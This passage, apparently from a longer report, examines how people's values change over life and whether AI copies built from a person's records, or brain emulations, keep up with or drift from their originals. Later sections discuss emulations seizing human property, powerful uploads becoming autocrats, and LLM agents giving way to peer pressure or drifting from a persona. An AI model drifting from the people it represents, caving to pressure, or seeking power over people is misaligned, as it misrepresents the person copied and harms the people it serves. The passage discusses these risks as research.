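One of the 183 questions, whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, is close to Anna's case. Kiley and Vaisey found some lasting changes on it among people aged 30 or under, but no sign of any among people over 30. By that evidence, Anna's change of mind between 40 and 50 is unusual. But on a few questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more than younger ones. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not have to think about some of these matters until later in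 life. Anna may not have had a settled view to return to, because she hadn't had to deal with the question until her father fell ill in her forties.

The method has weaknesses, and most of them favour the settled model. A misread question looks like a temporary change, so errors pull φ towards 0.5. If everyone's views shift in the same direction, the constant absorbs the shift and φ doesn't reflect it. Four years is also so short that a value rising by 0.02 standard deviations a year moves less than a tenth of a standard deviation over a whole panel. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, argues that the case for stability rests on short panels and conflicts with growing evidence from longer ones that people change after major life transitions. Using six long-running panels, Lersch proposes a model in which early experience leaves a lasting mark but later change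 is still possible. The two findings are compatible if most people, in most four-year periods, don't experience anything that would change their minds.

### What people expect of themselves

Someone deciding whether to be copied would have to guess how long the snapshot will stay accurate, and some evidence suggests that people overestimate this. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared the predictions of 18-year-olds with the recollections of 28-year-olds, and did the same for each later age (Live Science, *You May Not Recognize Yourself in 10 Years*). At every age, people expected less change than those ten years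 older remembered. The researchers called this the end of history illusion, because people seem to think that their own development has just finished. It also led participants to overpay for future chances to enjoy the things they liked now. Anna at 40 might likewise pay too much for a copy meant to speak for her at 60.

The study's weak point, as Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, is that it relied on people's memories of themselves instead of data on actual change. If 28-year-olds exaggerate how different they used to be, the 18-year-olds' predictions might be about right. The panel studies partly support this suspicion, since they find modest average changes in values and few lasting changes in attitudes, but they can't settle it because they didn't ask people to predict their later answers. A proper test would record people's predictions and question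 the same people again ten years later. Until someone does that for moral values, we know that people's forecasts and memories don't match, but not how much of the mismatch comes from errors in the forecasts.

### If the old never die

In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. If adults rarely change their minds for good, much of a change like this must come from younger people with different views replacing older people who die. Kiley and Vaisey think a great deal of cultural change happens this way. They found a clear exception in gay rights, where answers to all six questions showed lasting changes of mind during years of intense public argument and shifting positions among political leaders. Views on legalising marijuana also changed a lot in those years, but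 mainly through generational replacement.

A society of emulations might lose that mechanism. In a hypothetical population, 80% hold some view, only 20% of each new generation hold it, and nobody changes their mind. Each year the oldest 2% die and the same number of young adults join. After fifty years the newcomers have replaced everyone, and support has fallen to 20%. If everyone who would have died instead carries on as an emulation, the population doubles in fifty years and support falls only to 50%. After a hundred years it is still 40%. If no newcomers arrive, it stays at 80% indefinitely.

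This is an extreme case, because real people do sometimes change their minds. The gay rights figures suggest that a population without deaths could still change its views on a question that got enough public attention. But Kiley and Vaisey point out that attention is scarce, so views can change this way on only a few questions at a time. Applying results from four-year panels, or even 26-year ones, to minds that live for centuries is also a large extrapolation. Nobody has observed whether a person of 150 would still return to the baseline they had at 20.

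Two analyses of the same Dutch panel disagree about why older and younger people hold different values. Leijen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to when people were born, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute them mostly to age. The two explanations are hard to separate because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth. If Leijen and colleagues are right, a society whose members never died would largely keep the values its members formed when they were young. If Smallenbroek and Stanciu are right, its values could keep changing as its members aged, and universalism, which rose at every age they studied, might keep rising.

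## Do AI copies built from a person's records keep up with the person?

AI copies built from a person's records don't keep up with the person unless somebody updates them. Suppose a copy of Anna is made from her records when she is 40. If her father's later illness changes her view of assisted dying, the copy will still answer from what she had said by 40. On many questions this may do little harm, since most people's answers tend to return to a baseline. It does harm where a person has changed permanently. Newer records, retraining or a conversation can change the copy's answer about assisted dying, but a changed answer doesn't show that the copy reached it by reasoning.

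### How builders make a copy, and why it goes out of date

Park and colleagues put each person's interview in the prompt without changing the language model itself. The other main method is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a person's writings, adjusting its internal connections until it predicts that person's sentences better. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, which answered each one four times. Readers then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. Experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. On one question, the experts preferred a machine answer that was closer to his early work.

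Dennett published for more than fifty years, and fine-tuning a model on a whole career of writing doesn't mark which opinions the author still holds. The model can therefore sound just like someone while giving a view that they later revised, and even people who know the work well may not notice. The Dennett model also misdated his book *Freedom Evolves*.

A copy made by either method has two cut-off dates. One is the day Anna last said or wrote something that the builders collected, and the other is the date of the newest text used to train the language model. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models treat all their training text as if it came from the same time, although half of the facts in fast-changing fields go out of date within six months. Suppose Anna's records end in 2026 and the model's training text ends in 2028. The copy will give her 2026 opinion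 on anything she discussed and draw on what other people had written by 2028 for everything else. Anna may never have held that mixture of views.

### How well a new copy matches its person

A copy that misjudged Anna at 40 may well misjudge her at 50 too, even if she hasn't changed her mind about anything. So it matters how accurate the copies are to begin with, and the evidence on that is mixed.

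Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, released the answers of over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions, so that anyone could build copies of them (researchers in this field call such copies "digital twins"). In the first tests the copies scored about 72% on answers the builders had held back, or 88% of the score that people got by answering the same questions twice. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies. These had 164 outcomes between them, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers scored each copy by how close it came to its person:

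accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (length of the scale)

If Anna answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her copy answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This is a lenient measure, because even random answers score 0.63 on average. A second measure, calculated for each outcome, is the correlation between the copies' answers and people's own.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
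|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

By this measure, copies given two and a half hours of a person's answers were 0.014 more accurate than copies given no information about the person. Their advantage over copies given the person's age, income, politics and so on was statistically negligible. The correlations improved more but stayed weak, so the copies reveal little about how one person differs from another.

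Park and colleagues' copies look much better, with 72.8% exact matches against 60.4% for copies that had only demographic details. The researchers used a newer model, which may explain part of the gap. The questions probably matter too. The General Social Survey covers religion, family and politics, and people who talk about their lives for two hours tend to say something relevant to these subjects, whereas many of Peng and colleagues' studies presented situations that were new to the participants. The copies in *Synthetic Personalities*, built from a German household panel, also did well on other questions from that panel, with an accuracy of 0.788 on the closeness measure and a correlation of 0.59. If copies handle familiar subjects better than new situations, they may struggle to follow a change of mind like Anna's, which began with a situation she had not met before.

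The underlying model can also push a copy's moral judgements in one direction. People would often rather risk a harm by doing nothing than risk a smaller harm by acting. In a well-known test of this tendency, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave the test to copies of the Twin-2K participants, and between 0.2% and 9.4% of the copies refused, depending on which of five models they used. Many arguments about assisted dying depend on the difference between causing a death and letting one happen, so a copy of Anna might get her view wrong because the model gives that difference less weight than she does.

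### Checking a copy against a later self

No researchers seem to have made copies of people, waited months or years, and tested whether the copies had kept up with those who changed their minds. Park and colleagues retested people after two weeks. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes a research programme on copies of this kind, calls their results the strongest available evidence on how faithful a copy is, but also "not longitudinal".

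The closest attempt to test this used the Dutch panel in which Leijen and colleagues had tracked people's values. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built copies from people's answers from before 2023 and compared them with the same people's answers from 2023 and 2024. On the panel's regular questionnaires, which 500 of these people had answered, GPT-5.4 gave the person's exact answer 47.8% of the time with no information about them. Background details such as age and income raised this to 50.7%. Adding a summary of the person's earlier answers and the earlier answers most relevant to each question raised it to 53.1%. The best result with any model was 53.6%.

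These figures don't isolate changes of mind, because the copies weren't given the person's earlier answers to the same questions. If Anna's copy gets her latest view on assisted dying wrong, she may have changed her mind, or the copy may have been wrong about her earlier view too. The panel data already allow a better test. Researchers could give a copy Anna's old answers to the questions they plan to ask, and check whether it predicts her later answers more accurately than a baseline that assumes her answers stayed the same.

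An overall accuracy score would still be misleading. If 90 people out of 100 keep their view, copies that always repeat the old answer are right 90% of the time but miss every change. The test would have to score the ten people who changed their view separately and allow for copies that change their answers for no reason. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that when researchers asked simulated people the same questions twice, the usual methods with one model gave answers on opposite sides of the scale in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. The figure for real people who answered twice, ten days apart, was 8.1%. A new method reduced the simulated figure to 7.4%, so the problem looks fixable, but until builders fix it, a copy's inconsistent answers may look like a change of mind.

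A builder might instead ask the model to predict how Anna has changed since her last record. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, using an American panel survey. They gave models a person's answers from 1986 to 2011, including earlier answers to the same question, and had them predict what the person said in 2019. Larger models did better, but performance improved more slowly with size than on most other tasks of simulating people. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest in use, and the survey questions are more about health, money and relationships than about morals.

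Language models may also represent people's views better than they represent how those views change. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares models with repeated rounds of the World Values Survey and finds that they represent a country's values at one date better than changes in those values. Zhang and Ma looked for a similar weakness in copies of individuals, using surveys from different stages of the Covid pandemic. Telling the copies the date and what was happening at the time made almost no difference to accuracy, which stayed between 0.784 and 0.788 for the best model. The models usually recognised the dates and events, so either the events had little effect on people's answers or the models could not predict that effect.

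### Giving the copy new records

The obvious way to keep a copy up to date is to keep collecting data about the person. *PersonaTwin* (2025) acknowledges that its first description of a person is a snapshot that cannot reflect later changes, and adds a loop that revises the description after each new exchange. The system in *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) keeps collecting its user's conversations and vital signs so that the copy can change as the user does.

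New records give the copy Anna's revised view. If she writes in her diary that she now favours assisted dying, the copy can say the same the next day, and it can repeat her reasons if she wrote them down. But it would have adopted the opposite conclusion just as readily if she had written that instead, so it follows her moral development through her records, as a good biographer does.

The copy still has the old records, however, so it needs a way to choose between Anna at 40 and Anna at 50. The "Digital Me" system uses decay functions, which give memories less priority as they age. This works for opinions she has changed for good, but it discounts useful evidence about most attitudes, where Kiley and Vaisey found little lasting change. To use decay only where it helps, a builder would have to know in advance which of Anna's opinions had really changed. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a copy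 whose memory keeps taking in new beliefs while the system discourages its personality from drifting. Someone then has to decide whether a new moral conviction counts as a belief or as part of the personality.

New records may not come from the person. In *PersonaTwin*, the response that updates the copy can be real or simulated. A copy that updates on simulated responses is learning from the model's predictions about Anna, and *Synthetic Personalities* cites evidence that bias grows as builders add more model-written material to a description. A resulting change in the copy's values would be a fairly pure case of value drift, since neither Anna's experience nor any argument would have caused it.

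The software must also find the new material. The blog post *Be careful, Karen* describes a copy of a colleague that never opened the folder containing the latest meeting records. Its reply began by regretting six months of silence, although the author and the real Karen had spoken nine hours earlier. Similarly, a copy of Anna with ten new years of diary on file can still answer as she would have at 40. Karen's case is one builder's anecdote, but this kind of failure would be hard for an outsider to spot.

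### Retraining the model

Builders can also fine-tune the copy again on Anna's recent writings. This too gives the copy her conclusions, but it is hard to see what else the training has changed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes a trade-off in which learning new material may erase older knowledge that is still correct, while preventing that loss may preserve outdated knowledge.

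More often, the model's maker retrains or replaces it for everyone, for reasons unrelated to Anna. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that the behaviour of models in use can change between versions without announcement, and not steadily in one direction. Her copy might become more permissive in one release and less so in the next.

Training on other people's data can make a copy more accurate. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on some participants' interviews and survey answers, then tested it on different participants. It matched 75.2% of their answers, up from 69.0% before the training, because it had learned how people who talk in a certain way tend to answer. If many people like Anna nursed a dying parent and came to favour assisted dying, and an operator trained the model on their answers, her copy might adopt that view before Anna herself did. The copy would be right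 about her, but it would have changed because of other people's experience, without being given a reason and weighing it.

### Telling the copy in conversation

The copy can respond to an argument only in conversation. Someone can describe the father's last months, set out the case for changing the law and ask the copy what it thinks now. Current models can follow such an argument and object to its weak points. If the copy then gives a different answer, it may have revised its view because of the reasons it was given, but it may also have given way to pressure or stopped imitating Anna.

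Studies of ordinary AI agents, which were not copies of anyone, give some reason to doubt that a copy would change its mind when the person would. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, learned that other agents disagreed with them. On average, they were much easier to move from "yes" to "no" than from "no" to "yes", which is odd if they were responding to the merits. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge whether an argument would change someone's belief, once in the first person and once as an observer. The two sets of verdicts agreed 90% of the time for one model but only 41% for another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was easily persuaded in the first person and resistant as an observer. A model might therefore change its mind when told to be a particular person, yet predict that the same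 person would not be persuaded when asked as an observer.

A copy may also drift away from the person during a long conversation. *Stable Personas* (2026) followed simulated characters through conversations of 18 turns. They kept describing themselves in much the same way, but their behaviour came to show less of the character. So if Anna's copy agrees about assisted dying at the end of a long argument, the opinion may be more the model's than Anna's. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that inserting the full description of the person again during the conversation works fairly well. But a description of Anna at 40 includes her opinion at 40, so repeating it would also tend to undo any change that the copy had made for good reasons. The same paper warns that "stability is not validity", since a method that keeps a profile steady will preserve an inaccurate one equally well.

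A fairer test would give Anna and the copy the same strong and weak arguments for one conclusion and compare which arguments persuade each of them. If every argument persuades the copy, it is only being agreeable. If it accepts good arguments that don't persuade Anna, it is reasoning by the model's standards rather than hers. Even a copy that passed would not retain the discussion unless the operator saved it, and saving it would add to Anna's records a discussion she never took part in.

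### The ethics of digital duplicates

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use "digital duplicate" for a partial digital recreation of a real person that can do things without anyone directly controlling it. They see real uses for duplicates. A professor's duplicate could tutor students at any hour, and a dying author's could finish the book. They also list harms, among them identity theft, deception and poor likenesses that misrepresent people. They propose that making and using a duplicate is permissible when all of these conditions hold:

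- The person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
- It brings at least some small benefit.
- People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Those responsible take suitable steps to reduce the risks.
- The situation doesn't call for the real person to be present.

The conditions are meant to be sufficient, so a duplicate that fails one isn't necessarily wrong. Danaher and Nyholm think the Dennett model meets them, because Dennett agreed to it and its makers were open about what it was.

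Anna has some protection against an outdated copy, because she can withdraw at 50 the consent she gave at 40. Danaher and Nyholm would also require new consent for planned changes to the duplicate or its use. They don't require it when the person changes, although that can make an accurate copy inaccurate without any change to the software. Their transparency condition doesn't address this problem either, since someone may know that they are talking to software but not that its opinions are ten years old. A label giving the date of the newest records would help and take little effort to add.

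Withdrawing consent may also come too late. Danaher and Nyholm suspect that reducing the risks will be the hardest condition to meet in practice, because digital files are easy to copy and pass on. Anna could find a copy of her 40-year-old self campaigning against a law that she now supports. Some purposes also need the real person for a reason that has little to do with intimacy or respect. For example, a friend who hopes to change Anna's mind can't do so by persuading her duplicate.

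In the more recent *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, including Nyholm and Schwitzgebel (2026), are warier of general rules. They want each duplicate treated as a tool for a particular context, with the weight of concerns such as authenticity varying between, say, medicine and entertainment. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) criticises the name "digital twin", which comes from industry. There, a digital twin of a jet engine typically receives a stream of data from the engine. The name may therefore lead people to assume that an AI copy of a person is up to date, even if it was made from one interview and receives no new data.

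### Copies of the dead

In 2023, a few months after the paper about the model trained on his writing appeared, Dennett published an article calling for a ban on making "counterfeit people", his term for artificial beings that pass for human. The model's training texts could not have included that article. Dennett died in April 2024. Builders could now add the article and anything else he wrote in his last year. After that, they would have only old letters and other people's memories to add, which might make the model more accurate about what he thought while he was alive but can't update it past his death.

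The copy can still change, because its operator can retrain it and people can talk to it. Suppose a company runs a copy of a man who died in 2024 on a language model trained in 2040. Where his records don't cover a moral question, the model draws on what people were writing by 2040. The panel studies suggest this is usually a bad guess about what he would have come to think, though his relatives may be pleased that his views seem up to date. If the copy saves its conversations, it might also come to agree increasingly with his widow, who talks to it every evening. If he were alive, someone could ask him whether the copy was right.

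Whether it is bad for a copy to stay unchanged depends on its use. A student who questions a copy of a genocide survivor ought to hear what the survivor said, and any later change in the copy's outlook would falsify the testimony. But if a copy of a grandmother advises her grandchildren, its advice will fit their world less well every year. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* argues that copies might provide some benefits of a longer life, including some of the goods of relationships, even if they don't literally extend the person's existence. If a longer life is valuable partly because it gives us time to change our minds, a copy that needs new records from a living person in order to change can't provide that benefit.

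Danaher and Nyholm advise getting people's consent before they die. If someone died without giving it, they suggest a waiting period, perhaps about 70 years as in copyright law, because they think a dead person's interest in how others use their likeness weakens with time. After 70 years, the copy's moral opinions would be at least that old, and people would probably consult it because of their age.

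## How would an emulation's values change, and would it still agree with its original?

An emulation that could learn would start with its original's values and then move away from them, because it would be living a different life. How far it moved would depend on how long it ran, how fast, and what happened to it. A society of emulations could also change its values without any member changing their mind, if employers copied some people more often than others. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about such a society, expects uneven copying to cause most of the change in values at first.

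### Uneven copying

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer whom someone asks for permission to pay for another copy of her. She doesn't mind having a double, so she asks only whether it would find its life worth living. If it could earn more than it needs, she agrees. She may agree even if it starts life owing the price of its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each new lawyer pushes wages down, and the copying stops only when wages reach the lowest level she would accept for a copy. Most emulated lawyers might refuse to reason like this, but a few who accept it could fill the profession with copies of themselves.

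Hanson concludes that the dominant values would soon be those of the few people willing to work for the least. Among ordinary humans such selection is slow, because children take decades to raise and may reject their parents' beliefs. A copy is ready to work at once and has exactly the same values as its original. Lenders would speed this up by seeking capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay.

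A small advantage in copying is enough. Suppose there are equal numbers of emulations of Anna and of Ben, who is just as skilled. Ben thinks a life of almost continuous work is well worth living, and Anna doesn't. In each round of copying, employers make 10% more copies of each Ben than of each Anna. After n rounds, the number of Bens for every Anna is

1.1ⁿ

After 50 rounds there are about 117 Bens for every Anna. Support for Ben's view in opinion polls would rise from 50% to over 99%, although no Anna or Ben had changed their mind. If Ben had started as one emulation in a thousand, his copies would be the majority after 73 rounds, or about six years at one round a month.

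A population's average values can even move in the opposite direction from those of every member. Suppose enthusiasm for work is scored from 0 to 10, and the Annas start at 4 and the Bens at 8, so the average is 6. Over the 50 rounds, each person's score falls by 1. The average still rises to almost 7, because nearly everyone left in the poll is a Ben. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that individual emulations had become more enthusiastic about work.

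Value drift and moral development are both changes in an agent. No agent in this population became more enthusiastic about work, so neither term describes what happened here. Anna's copies may all still agree with her, but they would have very little influence.

This kind of selection can only favour values that somebody already holds, so it eventually has nothing new to select. Once copies of the most willing few have filled the jobs, Hanson expects further change to go only as fast as people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. At that point, changes within minds start to matter for the whole population, because if one copy of Ben comes to care even less about leisure, employers will copy that one.

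### Hanson's predictions and their critics

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the resulting world, usually assuming competitive markets and little regulation. Most wages go to about 1,000 "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one human. Most emulations are near the age at which people do their best work, which he puts at 50 or more, and they earn little more than the cost of their hardware. Many are "spurs", copies made at the start of a working day that end or retire by its close.

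In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld collects the book's predictions about values and adds others. These predictions rest on quite different mechanisms.

| Prediction about emulations | Reason | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| They think a life with little leisure is worth living | People who disagree make fewer copies | Uneven copying |
| They hardly mind the end of one copy if others survive | People who do mind refuse to make short-lived copies | Uneven copying |
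| They oppose war more and prefer peace to excitement | Most are 50 or older | Age |
| They value order, hierarchy and religion more, and tolerance and travel less | They are poorer than people in rich countries | Surroundings |
| They care more about animals | They have no use for farm animals or animal testing | Surroundings |
| They care less about preserving nature | Its destruction wouldn't kill them, and virtual parks are cheap | Surroundings |
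| They care less about other people's suffering | They seldom suffer themselves | Surroundings |

Oesterheld expects more regulation than Hanson does and advises readers to let such arguments shift a probability "by single percentage points at most". Oesterheld is cautious partly because the notes also try to guess the values of other civilisations, but thinks prediction is very difficult even for Earth. Some of the arguments also conflict. Emulations might be more compassionate because most of them would have no children, and less compassionate because they would seldom suffer. The net effect is unclear because nobody knows how large either effect is.

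Bryan Caplan, another economist, objects to Hanson's method in a 2016 review on Econlib. In much of the book, Hanson predicts how emulations will behave from how humans typically behave in the same situation, but he also says that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans. Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and concludes that most of Hanson's detail is roughly the opposite of what would happen. He also denies that poverty makes people conservative, arguing that richer people and societies tend to be more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones.

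These objections most weaken the predictions based on surroundings. If employers choose people who are unusually willing to work, we can't learn much about those people from how poverty affects average people. Hanson allows for selection on some traits, such as intelligence and conscientiousness, but the prediction of a return to farmers' values still relies on evidence from ordinary populations. The objections don't undermine the predictions based on uneven copying, which Caplan relies on more heavily than Hanson does. Those predictions require only that some people are copied more than others and that copies inherit values exactly.

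A law could remove the first condition. If each person could have at most 100 copies, Anna and Ben would both eventually reach the limit and have equal numbers again. Hanson thinks enforcing such a law would take strong surveillance and coordination between countries. So the most solid part of the forecast depends on a guess about politics, and Oesterheld disagrees with Hanson's guess.

Some of the listed changes may not be changes of values in a deep sense. Hanson uses "values" for all preferences, desires and moral convictions. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, an account of a debate with Hanson, reports that a critic named Katja objected by separating what she enjoys from what she wants the world to be like. She said she would be happy to stop liking broccoli, but wouldn't want to stop caring whether she has food she likes. Similarly, someone who cares less about forests because losing them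 no longer threatens anybody's life may have kept the value (human survival) and updated a belief, while someone who stopped loving forests for themselves would have lost a value.

### Age, speed and surroundings

A particular copy of Anna would come to disagree with her only if something changed in that copy. Uneven copying can't explain such a disagreement.

Some of the change would come from ordinary aging. The panel studies found that this effect is small over a decade, but an emulation might live for centuries. In 1994 Hanson thought that minds might go mad after a few hundred or a few thousand years, or gradually lose the ability to learn. By 2016 he expected them to lose the ability to learn. He argues that brains, like other complex systems, become inflexible as they adapt to a particular environment, so emulations would have to retire within a few subjective centuries. An old emulation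 might then stop changing even though its learning rules still worked perfectly.

Speed multiplies the effect of age. A copy that runs at 1,000 times human speed lives about 19 years in a week. If Anna has herself scanned on a Monday, by the following Monday her copy may have had time for a career and a marriage. Rare events also become likely. Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of deciding to seize the property of biological humans. If a hundred generations pass in one calendar year, the chance that it happens in that year is

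1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Caplan argues that this follows from Hanson's own assumptions, but he doesn't expect it to happen, because he thinks employers would select docile people. The same arithmetic applies to any change in values that is unlikely in a single lifetime.

A fast copy would also lose touch with the human world. A ten-minute phone call with Anna would take her copy nearly seven days, and if she stopped for ten seconds to think, it would wait almost three hours. The copy would presumably prefer to talk to others running at its own speed, and Hanson expects separate "speed cultures" to form, with speeds clustering about a factor of eight apart. News from the human world would arrive very slowly. If a country changed its law on assisted dying, Anna could see how it worked out after five years, while the copy would have to wait 5,000 subjective years, with plenty of time to think about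 the question but almost no new evidence.

The copy's surroundings might affect its opinion of assisted dying more directly. Anna changed her mind while nursing a man whose body was failing. The emulations Hanson describes don't get ill or feel physical pain, and they can keep backups. He expects selection to favour people who regard the end of a copy as not much worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. A copy of Anna that lived among such people might pick up their attitude. It could come to favour assisted dying, as she did, but because it no longer took death seriously. Anna at 50 might be appalled by that reason, even though she and her copy agreed.

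### Power

Emulations could run faster than people, copy themselves and perhaps improve their own abilities, so some might become very powerful. Dearnaley's forum essay *3. Uploading* warns that a faithful copy of a person would keep that person's self-interest. Humans aren't reliably devoted to others' welfare, which is why they need locks and police. The essay also argues that power makes this worse, so that even a very moral person might become an autocrat who manages everyone's life for their own good.

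As evidence, Dearnaley cites the record of dictators, few of whom have served their citizens well, but concedes that the sample may be biased. Ruthless people are more likely to seek and win absolute power, so the record would look much the same even if power changed nobody. As with Ben and Anna, the values common among the powerful may reflect who gets power rather than how power changes them. This matters for emulations because carefully choosing the first people to copy would exclude the ruthless but wouldn't stop power from corrupting a decent person.

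Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, recommend choosing a volunteer who scores high on benevolence and universalism and low on power and tradition, using Schwartz's list of values. They also suggest a long training period, like that of the first astronauts, so that the selectors get to know the candidates. How much this would achieve depends on how long the chosen values last. Suppose the selectors choose someone who scores two standard deviations above average on benevolence. If scores correlate at 0.44 over twelve years, as Leijen and colleagues found on average across values in the Dutch panel, the best guess for that person's score twelve years later is 0.44 × 2, or about 0.9 standard deviations above average.

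Much of this fall comes from luck on the first test rather than a change in the person, because anyone who gets an extreme result on a single test has probably been lucky. This is the main reason the expected score is already down to 1.5 after six weeks, given the correlation of 0.75 over that period. Testing candidates repeatedly during the training period would remove most of the luck, but it wouldn't show how they would behave with powers that no candidate has ever had.

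### The argument from maturity

Worley (2019) replies to Hanson with a more hopeful forecast in *Map and Territory Cross-Posts*, a collection of forum essays. It starts from Hanson's premise that most emulations would be middle-aged or older. Worley argues that people mature with age, so a society of fifty-year-olds should be wiser than ours. Worley draws on psychologists such as Lawrence Kohlberg and Robert Kegan, who held that people pass through stages of increasingly complex thinking. In Kohlberg's scheme, people at a conventional stage judge right and wrong by their group's rules and expectations, while people at a post-conventional stage judge the rules themselves by principles they have thought through.

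Worley expects more emulations than humans to reach the later stages. They would have better self-control, cooperate more easily, and need fewer written laws because they would rely on the judgement of respected members. Their religions would moralise less. Hanson also expects emulations to be older and, with age, more trusting and agreeable, but he predicts a return to hierarchy and traditional religion.

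The stage theories are a weak foundation for this. The essay *are adult developmental stages real* (2017) lists the criteria such a theory would have to meet: tests detect the stages reliably, most people progress to later stages as they get older, nobody skips a stage, and people reach the stages at the ages the theory gives, if it gives any. The essay finds that most of the theories don't appear to meet these criteria.

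It is also unclear whether "later" means "better", or whether the differences have an order at all. The forum post *Do “adult developmental stages” theories have any pre-theoretic motivation?* gives the example of people who prefer apples and people who prefer oranges. Neither group is further along than the other. A person who keeps the rules out of loyalty and a person who questions them on principle might differ in the same way. The fact that questioning rules on principle tends to come later in life doesn't show that it is an improvement, so we need another reason to call the second person more mature.

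Even a good description of the stages of human development might not apply to emulations. Dawson-Tunik, Fischer and Stein, in *Do Stages Belong at the Center of Developmental Theory?*, argue that stages describe development but don't explain it. We can't use a description of how people changed between 20 and 50 in ordinary families and jobs to predict how someone would change over 200 years in a virtual office. We would need to know what caused the changes and whether any of those causes were present in the office. Development can also be uneven. The forum post *leading and trailing edge of development*, whose author defends the idea of stages, notes that a person may be at an advanced stage at work and a much earlier one in their love life. An emulation that did little but work might mature only in how it works.

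Worley's argument doesn't depend entirely on stages, and he considers the general link between age and maturity its safest part. He also grants that an emulation with a dull, repetitive job might be happier with simpler thoughts, so employers wouldn't always prefer mature emulations. The panel studies give some support to the link between age and maturity, since concern for everyone's welfare rises with age. But concern for tradition and security rises too, and on many questions people over 30 made fewer lasting changes of mind than younger people. A society of fifty-year-olds might therefore be kinder than ours but also harder to persuade.

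Even if the argument works, it compares a population of fifty-year-olds with one that includes teenagers, and that difference could exist without any copy maturing. An emulation made from Anna at 50 starts out as mature as she is, and if it runs for a single working day, it has no time to become wiser. Only a copy that ran for years could do that, and we can't tell from the population's average age whether it would.

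### Whether the copy would still care about Anna

A copy could disagree with Anna about many things and still look after her. Wyeth (2025) distinguishes two claims in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. "Weak upload sufficiency" holds that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, so that if Anna's emulation became extremely powerful, it would protect her and try to make her life better. "Strong upload sufficiency" holds that near-perfect agreement is possible, even to the point where the emulation acts purely to achieve what the original wanted before the scan. Wyeth proposes fast copies of people as a safer route to very capable AI, and this proposal depends on how far these claims are true.

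Wyeth is confident that the weak claim is true and thinks the strong one is roughly true of some people but not all. The support is mostly introspective. Wyeth feels affection for past selves, expects to feel the same towards an original, and has seen no solid argument to the contrary. This is reasonable evidence about one person's feelings today, weaker evidence about other people's, and very weak evidence about those of a copy that has lived for a thousand years. The weak claim is also compatible with Dearnaley's fears, because people sometimes cheat a brother or sister out of an inheritance even though they care a little about them.

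Wyeth points out a problem with the strong claim. After a single scan, the emulation's state of mind would tend to drift away from the original's. The emulation would have to keep studying Anna to know what she now wanted, and even then it might not want the same things. Wyeth suspects that in most cases strong agreement would eventually decay into the weak kind, or worse. One reader replied that a much faster copy would diverge quickly, since even the reader's own values had changed over the past ten years. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse such changes, but the reader disputed this. Another reader suggested that the software keep updating its model of the person from new observations, as builders of record-based copies try to do. Resetting the emulation would also limit the drift.

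Anna and her copy might also conflict before either of them has changed. Some values refer to the person who holds them. Philosophers call these values indexical, after words like "I" and "here", whose meaning depends on who says them and where. Wyeth wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, which isn't the same as wanting someone to solve them. On the day of the scan, Anna and her copy both think "I want to go on living in my house with my husband", but at most one of them can easily do so.

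For the copy to want what Anna wants, something must change what "I" refers to, which Wyeth calls re-centring. The copy might come to want Anna to have the house, or Anna might be content for the copy to have it. Wyeth expects re-centring to fail for people whose values are highly indexical. It should be easiest for someone with very impersonal aims, such as a devoted altruist who wants less suffering and doesn't mind who reduces it. Most people have values of both kinds. Anna's opinion that the law should forbid assisted dying doesn't refer to her, so on the first day she and her copy agree about it completely, even while they argue over the house.

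### A frozen copy against a learning copy

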